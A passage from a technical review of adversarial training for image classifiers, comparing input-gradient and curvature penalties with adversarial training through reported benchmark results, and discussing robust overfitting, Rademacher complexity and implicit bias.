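| Roth and colleagues, theorem | Deep ReLU network | Any clean loss plus a norm of the change in logits | All allowed perturbations in one linear region; infinite step size for PGD to match the power method | Same objective, but not that of Mądry and colleagues |
| Roth and colleagues, experiments | Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Penalties tuned to similar clean accuracy | Similar measured robustness under PGD |
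| Bungert and colleagues, identity | Any binary classifier | 0–1 loss, or absolute loss with scores from 0 to 1 | None on the size of the budget | Same objective for every classifier |
| Bungert and colleagues, convex problem | All possible binary classifiers | The same | Search not limited to a network | Solutions of each problem give solutions of the other |
| Lunk and colleagues, theorem | Two-layer ReLU network with weight decay | Several, including cross-entropy | Data and width go to infinity; budget and weight decay go to zero at linked rates | Convergence of minimizers, for an objective that equals adversarial training only with certain losses |
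| Lunk and colleagues, experiments | Residual networks on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Total variation objective in place of adversarial training | Similar measured robustness and gradient sparsity |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Kernel regression | Squared error | Adversary perturbs features | Exact formula, but no fixed penalty; an upper bound for perturbed inputs |

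## Experiments that replace adversarial training with an explicit penalty

These theorems don't show how much robustness a penalty gives a real network at realistic perturbation sizes, so researchers have trained networks with penalties on the input gradient or on curvature, attacked them, and compared the results with adversarial training. For several years, the penalties either did clearly worse than adversarial training or had been tested only against weak attacks. In 2024, a penalty on the gradient at natural (unperturbed) images achieved about 90% of the robustness of adversarial training on a large benchmark. This result seems to depend on smooth activation functions.

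### Early tests on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived double backpropagation as a defense. They trained small convolutional networks on images of digits and letters with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. They tested accuracy against FGSM and a targeted version of it, both single-step attacks. The penalized networks did best on adversarial examples made for other networks, which is weak evidence of robustness because such examples do not exploit a network's own weak points. Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that the penalized networks seem vulnerable to examples made for them.

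Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10, some with gradient penalties, some on one-step adversarial examples and some on seven-step PGD examples, and varied the strength of each method. They attacked the networks with PGD, which is stronger than one-step attacks, but kept the perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range. All the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as the first-order expansion predicts for such small perturbations.

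A much better set of attacks appears in the work of Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. They ran four attacks on each of 1,000 images, including two that do not rely on the local gradient, and counted the most successful one. Their networks used ReLUs, and they computed the penalty in two ways. One was exact double backpropagation. The other estimated the squared slope from two values of the loss:

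$$\Big(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\Big)^2$$

Here d is the FGSM direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the length of the step.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |
| Penalty, exact gradient | 87.4% | 66.1% | 19.6% | 9.9 hours |
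| Penalty, estimated with h = 0.1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 points more robust than their best penalty. Against attacks of size 8/255, that is true of the network adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, but the network adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead of the penalty.

The more interesting result is that the rough estimate beat the exact gradient by so much. Accuracy at 8/255 was 15.8% with a step of 0.0001, rose to 41.3% with a step of 0.1 and fell back to 16.1% with a step of 1. If only the slope at the natural image mattered, a longer step should not have helped. Finlay and Oberman explain that it also penalizes the error of the linear approximation. In effect, their penalty is the squared rise in loss under a small FGSM attack, so it is closer to adversarial training than its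 name suggests. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. The shortest steps should have matched the exact gradient, but they did worse.)

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues first measured how adversarial training changes a network. Before adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 4/255 but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After some further training on adversarial examples, it had 61.0% accuracy against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD. PGD's 20 steps now lowered accuracy only slightly more than FGSM's single step because the loss had become almost linear around each image.

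They then tried to produce the same effect with a penalty on the squared difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient a short distance away in the FGSM direction. The distance has to be finite for the penalty to detect the jumps in a ReLU network's slope. With this penalty, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wide residual network reached 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training.

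Running PGD for more steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, so most of this robustness is probably real. But PGD can overstate robustness by several points, including for adversarially trained networks. In both this experiment and the more successful version of Finlay and Oberman's, the penalty also evaluated the network at a shifted input, so neither shows what a penalty at the natural input alone can do.

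### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested exactly that. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Swin-B, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture. Their training objective is

$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1,\qquad \epsilon=\tfrac{4}{255}$$

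with the gradient measured per unit of pixel value and the penalty computed by double backpropagation. Relative to the loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as heavy as the first-order expansion prescribes, so it corresponds to a budget of 6/255. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same pretrained network with three PGD steps per update.

The main test was AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks with no settings to tune. It counts an image as robustly classified only if every attack fails. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) says that researchers adopted AutoAttack as a standard after stronger attacks had broken many earlier defenses.

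| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly better accuracy on clean images. Its robust accuracy is 4.54 percentage points lower at that budget, 1.18 points lower at 2/255 and 0.42 points lower at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gaps at the two smaller budgets may understate the advantage of adversarial training, because training for a smaller budget might have given better results at those budgets.

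For larger budgets, the experiments used 100 steps of PGD because running AutoAttack at many budgets would take too much computation. The gap between the two accuracies widens beyond 4/255 but stays below 10 points up to 32/255. The small gap at large budgets is weak evidence of similarity, because both accuracies fall towards zero over that range and the gap eventually has to close.

The 51.58% accuracy does not seem to result from weak attacks. AutoAttack includes a method that uses no gradients, and doubling the iterations of the other methods lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08 points. The penalized network kept 63.59% accuracy on PGD examples made for the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on PGD examples made for the penalized network itself. One would expect the direct attack to be stronger if the penalized network's gradients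 help an attacker find adversarial examples instead of hiding them.

They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 42.05%. PGD with restarts, a weaker attack, overstated both by about 7 points, at 46.66% and 48.85%. The penalized network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%, but the adversarially trained baseline looks weak, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 79.4% for an adversarially trained network of similar size.

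### What the penalty costs

Double backpropagation takes a lot of computation, though less than several PGD steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the network and report the time for one batch of images on the same eight GPUs.

| Training of Swin-B | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Relative to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 | 25% |
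| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 | 63% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 8 | 2.94 | 100% |

How much computation the penalty saves depends on the number of attack steps in the adversarial training it replaces. By the same count, the seven-step training that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 needs 16 passes, more than three times as many as the penalty. Training on one-step FGSM examples needs only four, one fewer than the penalty, so the penalty is preferable to FGSM training only if it gives better results.

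On Swin-B, FGSM training with random starting points was only 0.8 points less robust than training with the penalty until about epoch 43 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and then it collapsed. By epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy against FGSM but 9.78% against 100-step PGD. The network trained with the penalty did not collapse this way in 100 epochs.

### Smooth activation functions

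Earlier researchers had used almost the same penalty and got much less from it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the cause was the jumps in a ReLU network's slope. Swin-B instead uses the GELU, a smooth function similar in shape to the ReLU. To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with GELUs or with SiLUs, another smooth function. The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they briefly retrained every version, including the one with ReLUs. Then they trained one copy of each version for 50 epochs with the penalty and another with adversarial training.

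| Activation | Penalty: clean accuracy | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smoothness raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty and by 1 or 2 points with adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy was only 16.94%, so it failed to train rather than just ending up less robust.

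Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of a ReLU network not being differentiable, which means that gradient descent on a penalty containing that gradient is not guaranteed to work. For example, suppose a hidden unit adds a·ReLU(wx + b) to the output. It contributes aw to the slope when it is on and nothing when it is off. A small change in b almost never changes this contribution, so the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, even though a larger change might switch the unit off and remove its contribution. The derivative therefore gives gradient descent no information about which units to switch. With a GELU, the slope changes gradually with b, so the derivative does provide this information.

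Adversarial training does not have this problem, because it differentiates the loss at a shifted input and never needs the derivative of a slope. Neither does Finlay and Oberman's estimated penalty, which may partly explain why it worked in ReLU networks when the exact penalty did not.

It is unclear how general the ResNet-50 failure is. The test used a single penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have left the ReLU network with better clean accuracy and perhaps more than 6.82% robust accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network did train with exact gradients and ReLUs, though it was not very robust. Smooth activations are not sufficient either. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training crashed even on smooth networks without an adaptive optimizer (one that adjusts the step size for each weight) and a small initial learning rate. A GELU with large incoming weights and small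 outgoing ones is almost indistinguishable from a ReLU, so the choice of activation does not by itself limit how sharply a network can bend.

Roth and colleagues predicted that methods with a single backward pass, such as gradient penalties and FGSM training, would protect poorly against iterative attacks. In these experiments, the prediction held for FGSM training on Swin-B but failed for the gradient penalty, since the penalized network kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is iterative. Exact gradient penalties have done as badly as Roth and colleagues expected in ReLU networks like those they used, but the ResNet-50 experiment suggests that the single backward pass is not the cause. If it were, changing the activation function should not have made so much difference.

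### Other penalties

Similar robustness does not imply that adversarial training works by shrinking gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B with a penalty that encourages the gradient of a class score (not of the loss) to align with the edges in the image, regardless of the gradient's size. This network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of what adversarial training achieved, with 76.80% clean accuracy. Expanding the adversarial loss does not lead to such a penalty, so two networks can resist the same attack to a considerable degree after training on quite different objectives.

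*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) computes a penalty without using input gradients. At each ReLU layer, the method subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it, then passes the difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives a direction in logit space. The penalty measures how far the prediction moves when a random multiple of that direction is added to the network's logits.

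The experiments used AutoAttack to test a convolutional network on MNIST, with the ℓ2 budget set as a fraction of each image's ℓ2 norm. The defended networks were all trained with a budget of 0.075, although for the penalty this was an intended budget.

| Budget, as a fraction of image length | Undefended | Penalty | Adversarial, 3 steps | Adversarial, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
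| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasize that the penalty matches three-step adversarial training up to a budget of 0.02, but even the undefended network loses less than one point of accuracy at that budget, so there is hardly any robustness to compare. At 0.150, the penalty helps a great deal but falls 12 points short of three-step training. They attribute the shortfall to large perturbations that switch many units on or off, which their penalty ignores. An epoch with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, slightly less than the 13.4 they estimate for three-step training. They do not claim that the results extend beyond MNIST.

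*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) proposes another penalty, on layer-by-layer derivatives, but tests it only with wrong labels and random input noise, so its results do not show whether the penalty protects against adversarial attacks.

### The remaining gap

The 4.54-point gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training on ImageNet could be due to higher-order terms in the expansion, poor optimization of the penalized objective, or poor tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already offered higher-order terms and poor tuning as explanations for the shortfall of their curvature penalty.

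Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues closed a fifth of the gap in robust accuracy by raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6. This increased robust accuracy to 52.48%, the best result they obtained by varying the weights, but reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Other settings, such as the learning rate, could still matter.

Poor optimization looks less likely to explain why the penalized network does worse under attack. If the optimizer had failed to find a good solution, the adversarially trained network should score better on the penalized objective than the network trained to minimize it. On validation images, the adversarially trained network probably scores worse, since its loss at the natural images is higher and its average gradient there is about the same size or slightly larger.

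The evidence for higher-order terms is more direct. At natural images, the penalized and adversarially trained networks are almost equally curved, and both are far less curved than an ordinarily trained one. But the penalized network is a mild case of a network that is flat at the data and steep nearby. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 validation images step by step towards their adversarial versions, the penalized network's gradient grew faster than the adversarially trained network's, its curvature rose sharply, and its loss became the higher of the two.

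The gap's growth also fits this explanation. A second-order error in the loss would quadruple with each doubling of the budget, and the gap grows by a factor of 2.8 from 1/255 to 2/255 and by a factor of 3.8 from 2/255 to 4/255. The match is only suggestive, because the gap is measured in accuracy rather than loss, and all the figures come from the same two networks.

If higher-order terms are responsible, computing the penalty at shifted inputs should help. Adding Gaussian noise to the images before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Computing it at PGD examples gave 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training. However, that network had already been adversarially trained and was then trained with the penalty for just one epoch, so most of its robustness came from the adversarial training.

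Another possible explanation is that small gradients at the training images may not carry over to new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms fell on the training set during training but rose on the test set. Comparing the two networks' robust accuracy on their own training images would test this explanation, because if it is right, the gap should be much smaller there. Computing the penalized objective for both networks on the same images would give a firmer answer about optimization. Neither test requires new training.

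One could separate the other explanations by training pairs of networks from the same starting point at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with the same number of tuning runs for each method. If higher-order terms cause the gap, it should almost vanish at the smallest budget and grow faster than the budget. A gap that persisted at 1/255 would suggest that optimization or tuning is the cause, and extra tuning runs could tell them apart. A third network in each set, trained from the start with the penalty computed at PGD examples, would show whether evaluating the gradient away from the natural image is enough to close the gap.

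## Whether adversarial training controls capacity or reduces overfitting

A method that controls capacity limits what a model can fit, which should narrow the gap between its error on training data and on new data. With adversarial training, this gap can be measured on unaltered inputs (the *clean gap*) or under attack (the *adversarial gap*). On handwritten digits, adversarial training has lowered clean test error, as a regularizer should. On photographs, the clean gap is wider than after ordinary training. The adversarial gap is far wider still, and researchers have to stop training early to keep it from growing.

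### Lower clean error on handwritten digits

The best evidence that adversarial training regularizes comes from the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. Adversarial training lowered the clean test error of a network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%. That network could not fit all the adversarial versions of its training images, so the researchers enlarged it to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and its test error was 1.14%, but adversarial training reduced the error to an average of 0.782% over five runs.

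So the extra units hurt the ordinary network and helped the adversarially trained one, as one expects of a regularizer. Perturbations that rotated the input slightly or added a scaled gradient regularized much less than FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues also needed a second regularizer, early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data stops improving. The clean validation error had become almost flat, so they used the adversarial validation error to decide when to stop.

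### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports their explanation that a robust decision boundary may have to be more complicated.

Classifying examples robustly can require a more complex boundary than classifying them correctly, as a case with three points shows. Two examples of one class are at (−1, 0.2) and (1, 0.2), and one example of the other class is at (0, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.1 separates the classes. But an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 can lower the outer two examples to height 0.05. Any straight line that keeps both of them on the correct side also has their midpoint, (0, 0.05), on that side, and the adversary can move the third example there. So no straight line is robust,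 but a boundary that bends over the middle example is.

Extra capacity also improved robustness on CIFAR-10. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) doubled the width of an already wide residual network, and its best robust test error fell from 43.2% to 41.8%. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argues instead that spare capacity makes a network less robust. Its evidence includes the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer only scales and thresholds the pixels and so leaves most of its capacity unused. But MNIST is unusual because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so thresholding removes small perturbations.

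Adversarial training's need for larger networks does not show that it fails to regularize, because a strong weight penalty can also leave a small network unable to fit its training data. The two gaps provide better evidence once the network is large enough to fit that data.

### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Under attack, the network classified almost all training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report nearly the same adversarial accuracies, 96% on training images and 47% on test images, a gap of about 49 percentage points.

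The clean gap is also wider than usual. Schmidt and colleagues report a clean test accuracy of about 87%. Clean training accuracy must be about 96% or more, since leaving an image unaltered is one of the adversary's options. That makes a clean gap of at least 9 points. The ordinarily trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean test accuracy, so its clean gap cannot have exceeded 4.8 points. (An undefended network may have almost no adversarial gap, but only because attacks succeed on its training images too.)

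To explain the adversarial gap, Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple model of the data. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, centered at θ for one class and −θ for the other. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error, because weak evidence from many coordinates adds up. Robust classification with a constant ℓ∞ budget ε needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

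$$n\sim\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Robust classification needs more examples because the adversary gains from every coordinate, including those whose weights are mostly noise. Averaging n examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class, gives weights equal to θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. The typical margin is about d. The adversary can reduce it by ε times the dual norm ‖w‖₁, which is roughly εdσ/√n when noise dominates the weights. The margin therefore stays positive only if n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. With ε fixed, increasing the image size from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels would multiply the number of examples needed for robust classification by 7, while clean classification would still need one.

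Schmidt and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, so in this model neither adversarial training nor any other regularizer can make up for too few examples. But real photographs are not Gaussian, and the result depends heavily on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first thresholds each coordinate does not. This fits the small adversarial gap that Schmidt and colleagues found on MNIST, and it is a reason not to generalize from the early successes on digits.

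### Robust overfitting

Part of the adversarial gap appears late in training. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps, and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They called this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried.

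| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final | Clean test error, best robust checkpoint | Clean test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first three rows, clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by 6 to 8 points, so the overfitting was not visible in the clean error. On ImageNet both errors rose, but Rice and colleagues started from networks others had already trained, and their final results varied a lot between epochs.

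The CIFAR-10 errors under attack include images that the network gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right until the adversary changes them. The first group fell from 13.9% to 13.4% of test images, while the second rose from 29.3% to 38.0%. The second share is the penalty that Bungert and colleagues derived for the 0–1 loss, so the late rise in robust error occurs because that penalty fails to generalize.

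A data-dependent penalty is averaged over the training images, so a network can make it small on those images without making it small on others, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for input gradients. Weight decay does not have this problem, because it depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for training and test data.

Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out data, whereas a stronger attack reveals the sudden collapse of FGSM training even on the training images.

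### Ordinary regularizers during adversarial training

If adversarial training provided enough regularization for its own objective, longer training should not hurt, and adding other regularizers should make little difference. Rice and colleagues tested several regularizers on a smaller residual network for CIFAR-10, choosing the best setting for each. These included cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

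| Added to adversarial training | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the final figure is for the network chosen using held-out images. None of the other methods matched early stopping when training ran to the end, and only the extra images clearly improved on it when combined with it. That fits the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a lack of data limits robustness.

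Enough ℓ1 or ℓ2 regularization closed the gap between robust training and test error, but left robust test error higher than early stopping did. Constraining capacity too much has this effect, but adversarial training of a large network does not.

The experiment shows that adversarial training does not regularize itself enough, since its best results depend on a separate regularizer, early stopping. Adversarial training may still be a regularizer, because weight decay, the standard example of one, also did not prevent robust overfitting at useful strengths.

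Adversarial training still overfits when the robustness term is written as an explicit penalty. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds to the clean loss a penalty on how much the adversary can change the network's predictions. Its robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.0% to 50.6% by the end of training. Its published error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also stopped ordinary PGD training early, its error was 42.3% against the same attack, so much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from early stopping.

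### Memorizing hard examples

A recent explanation links robust overfitting to the training images that the network fits last. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100 of adversarial training, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and drop on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images stayed the same. The drop in test accuracy was larger for larger perturbation budgets and only marginal in ordinary training.

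Lee and colleagues also removed the hard images after epoch 100, because timing alone would not show that these images cause the drop. Test accuracy rose, and more so in adversarial than in ordinary training. This need not conflict with the finding that more data helps, because the hardest images tend to be mislabeled or atypical of their class.

Lee and colleagues also prove, for a linear classifier, that an attack increases the training gradient more for examples near the decision boundary than for easy ones. With the logistic loss and an attack that lowers every margin by 0.7, the steepness of the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.50 for an example at margin 0.7, but only from 0.002 to 0.005 for one at margin 6. The adversarial penalty fades on confident predictions, so training concentrates on the examples that a network can fit only by memorizing them. Lee and colleagues propose softening the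 labels of hard examples, which adds another regularizer to adversarial training.

### The Rademacher complexity of the adversarial loss

Rademacher complexity, from learning theory, offers a more general way to compare the two gaps. It measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and it limits how far training and test loss can differ for any function in the class. Yin and colleagues asked how it changes when the functions stay the same but their outputs are computed under attack.

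For linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and an ℓ∞ adversary, the answer is

$$\mathfrak R_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_{\text{clean}}+\epsilon W\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

The adversarial complexity is also at least a constant times the last term. That term comes from the margin under attack, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. When the margins of n examples are multiplied by random signs and averaged, the second part becomes ε‖w‖₁ times the average of the signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size. The limit on ‖w‖₂ allows ‖w‖₁ to be as large as W√d. Limiting ‖w‖₁ directly removes the factor √d, and adding an ℓ1 penalty to adversarial training did reduce the adversarial gap in experiments on MNIST.

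So for a fixed class of linear functions, the adversary never reduces complexity, but the increase can be small. The clean complexity grows with the length of the inputs, which is proportional to √d for images with few black pixels. With a typical pixel value of 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, the extra term is less than a tenth of the clean complexity, so a 49-point gap on photographs needs some other explanation. The extra term matters more for sparse inputs, whose length is small compared with √d.

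For ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues limit the product of the layers' spectral norms to r and prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

$$r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\epsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big)$$

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the summed squares of all the training inputs. They contrast this with an earlier upper bound for clean data in which the dimension appears only through a logarithm. The comparison is suggestive but not quite like for like, because the clean bound also limits a second norm of every layer.

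The answer is more reassuring for the class of all bounded functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. For this class, under squared error and an ℓ2 adversary, More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Order Matter* that the adversarial complexity is at most twice the clean complexity. At each input, the worst loss comes from either the highest or the lowest output that the adversary can reach. As functions of the input, these extreme outputs also have Lipschitz constants of at most L, so the adversarial loss is the larger of the clean losses of two functions in the class.

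They also show that fitting noisy targets can make an adversarial gap unavoidable. Suppose the noise in the targets has variance 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.04, and the adversary can move the output by at most 0.1. The adversarial training loss is then at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09, while the test loss is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. But the same argument gives a clean gap of at least 0.21, so it does not explain why adversarial gaps are wider than clean ones.

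All these complexity results describe a whole class of functions. They leave open whether adversarial training tends to select simpler functions from the class.

### A gradient penalty in kernel regression

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a paper on data poisoning, proves that adding an input-gradient penalty to kernel ridge regression makes the fitted function simpler, in the sense that its effective degrees of freedom fall as the penalty grows. The effective degrees of freedom measure how many independent patterns in the training targets the model can fit. In plain kernel ridge regression with ridge penalty λ, a pattern to which the kernel gives strength k counts as k/(k + λ). With strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the total is 2.4. If a gradient penalty acted equally on all three patterns and raised λ to 1, the total would fall to 1.5. Granziol notes that the gradient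 penalty has exactly this effect for a linear kernel.

This does not contradict Yin and colleagues, who change the loss while keeping the set of functions fixed, whereas Granziol shows how a penalty changes the function that training selects. The theorem would be good evidence that adversarial training controls capacity if the penalty closely matched adversarial training, but it does so only to first order in the perturbation budget. The equation behind the theorem also penalizes the slope of the prediction, while an input-gradient penalty on squared error multiplies that slope by the model's error. The input-gradient penalty is therefore zero for a model that fits every training target exactly, however steep the model is.

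Granziol also trained deep residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a penalty on the loss gradient. Stronger penalties always lowered test accuracy on clean images, so making a network less flexible does not by itself improve its generalization to clean images.

### Implicit bias

A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, all with equally low training loss. The fit that training produces depends on the optimizer and the architecture, and researchers call their tendency to favor some fits over others *implicit bias*. This bias helps explain why ordinary networks generalize well without explicit regularization. If adversarial training controlled capacity tightly, implicit bias should have little effect on which fit training produces.

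Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, tested this, starting with linear classifiers that can fit all the training data even under attack. Gradient descent on an exponential loss, in the limit of small steps, converges in direction to the robust fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ adversary, this is the same as solving

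$$\min_w\;\|w\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every example}$$

for some λ that grows with the budget. The ℓ2 norm comes from the optimizer and the ℓ1 norm from the adversary. So adversarial training does contribute a norm penalty, but it acts together with another that the optimizer supplies. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, replaces the ℓ2 norm with ℓ1.

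The choice of optimizer can matter a great deal. In simulations, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar clean gaps after ordinary training, but after adversarial training on few examples, coordinate descent's adversarial gap was more than 20 points smaller. When the inputs are sparse and the true weights are not, however, theory favors the ℓ2 norm over the ℓ1 norm. At the largest budget for which a robust fit exists, all the methods find the same classifier, so implicit bias no longer matters.

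The architecture can have the same effect as the optimizer. Tsilivis and colleagues rewrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², which leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged. A weight of 4 requires u² to be at least 4, so keeping the sum of squares of the new parameters small keeps the ℓ1 norm of the original weights small. Gradient descent on the new parameters behaved much like coordinate descent.

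For networks, the evidence is experimental. Tsilivis and colleagues adversarially trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s, with a perturbation budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. On test images, sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 points higher on average over three runs, and it avoided robust overfitting. The two optimizers hardly differed after ordinary training. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, so nobody can yet predict which optimizer suits a given network. But two networks with perfect robust accuracy on the training set can differ in test robustness, so the adversarial objective leaves much undetermined.

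The implicit bias of ordinary training can close the generalization gap on clean inputs and still leave a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in well-separated clusters. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent finds a network that generalizes well to clean inputs, however wide the network is. But small perturbations cause it to misclassify inputs, even though a robust network that fits the same data exists.

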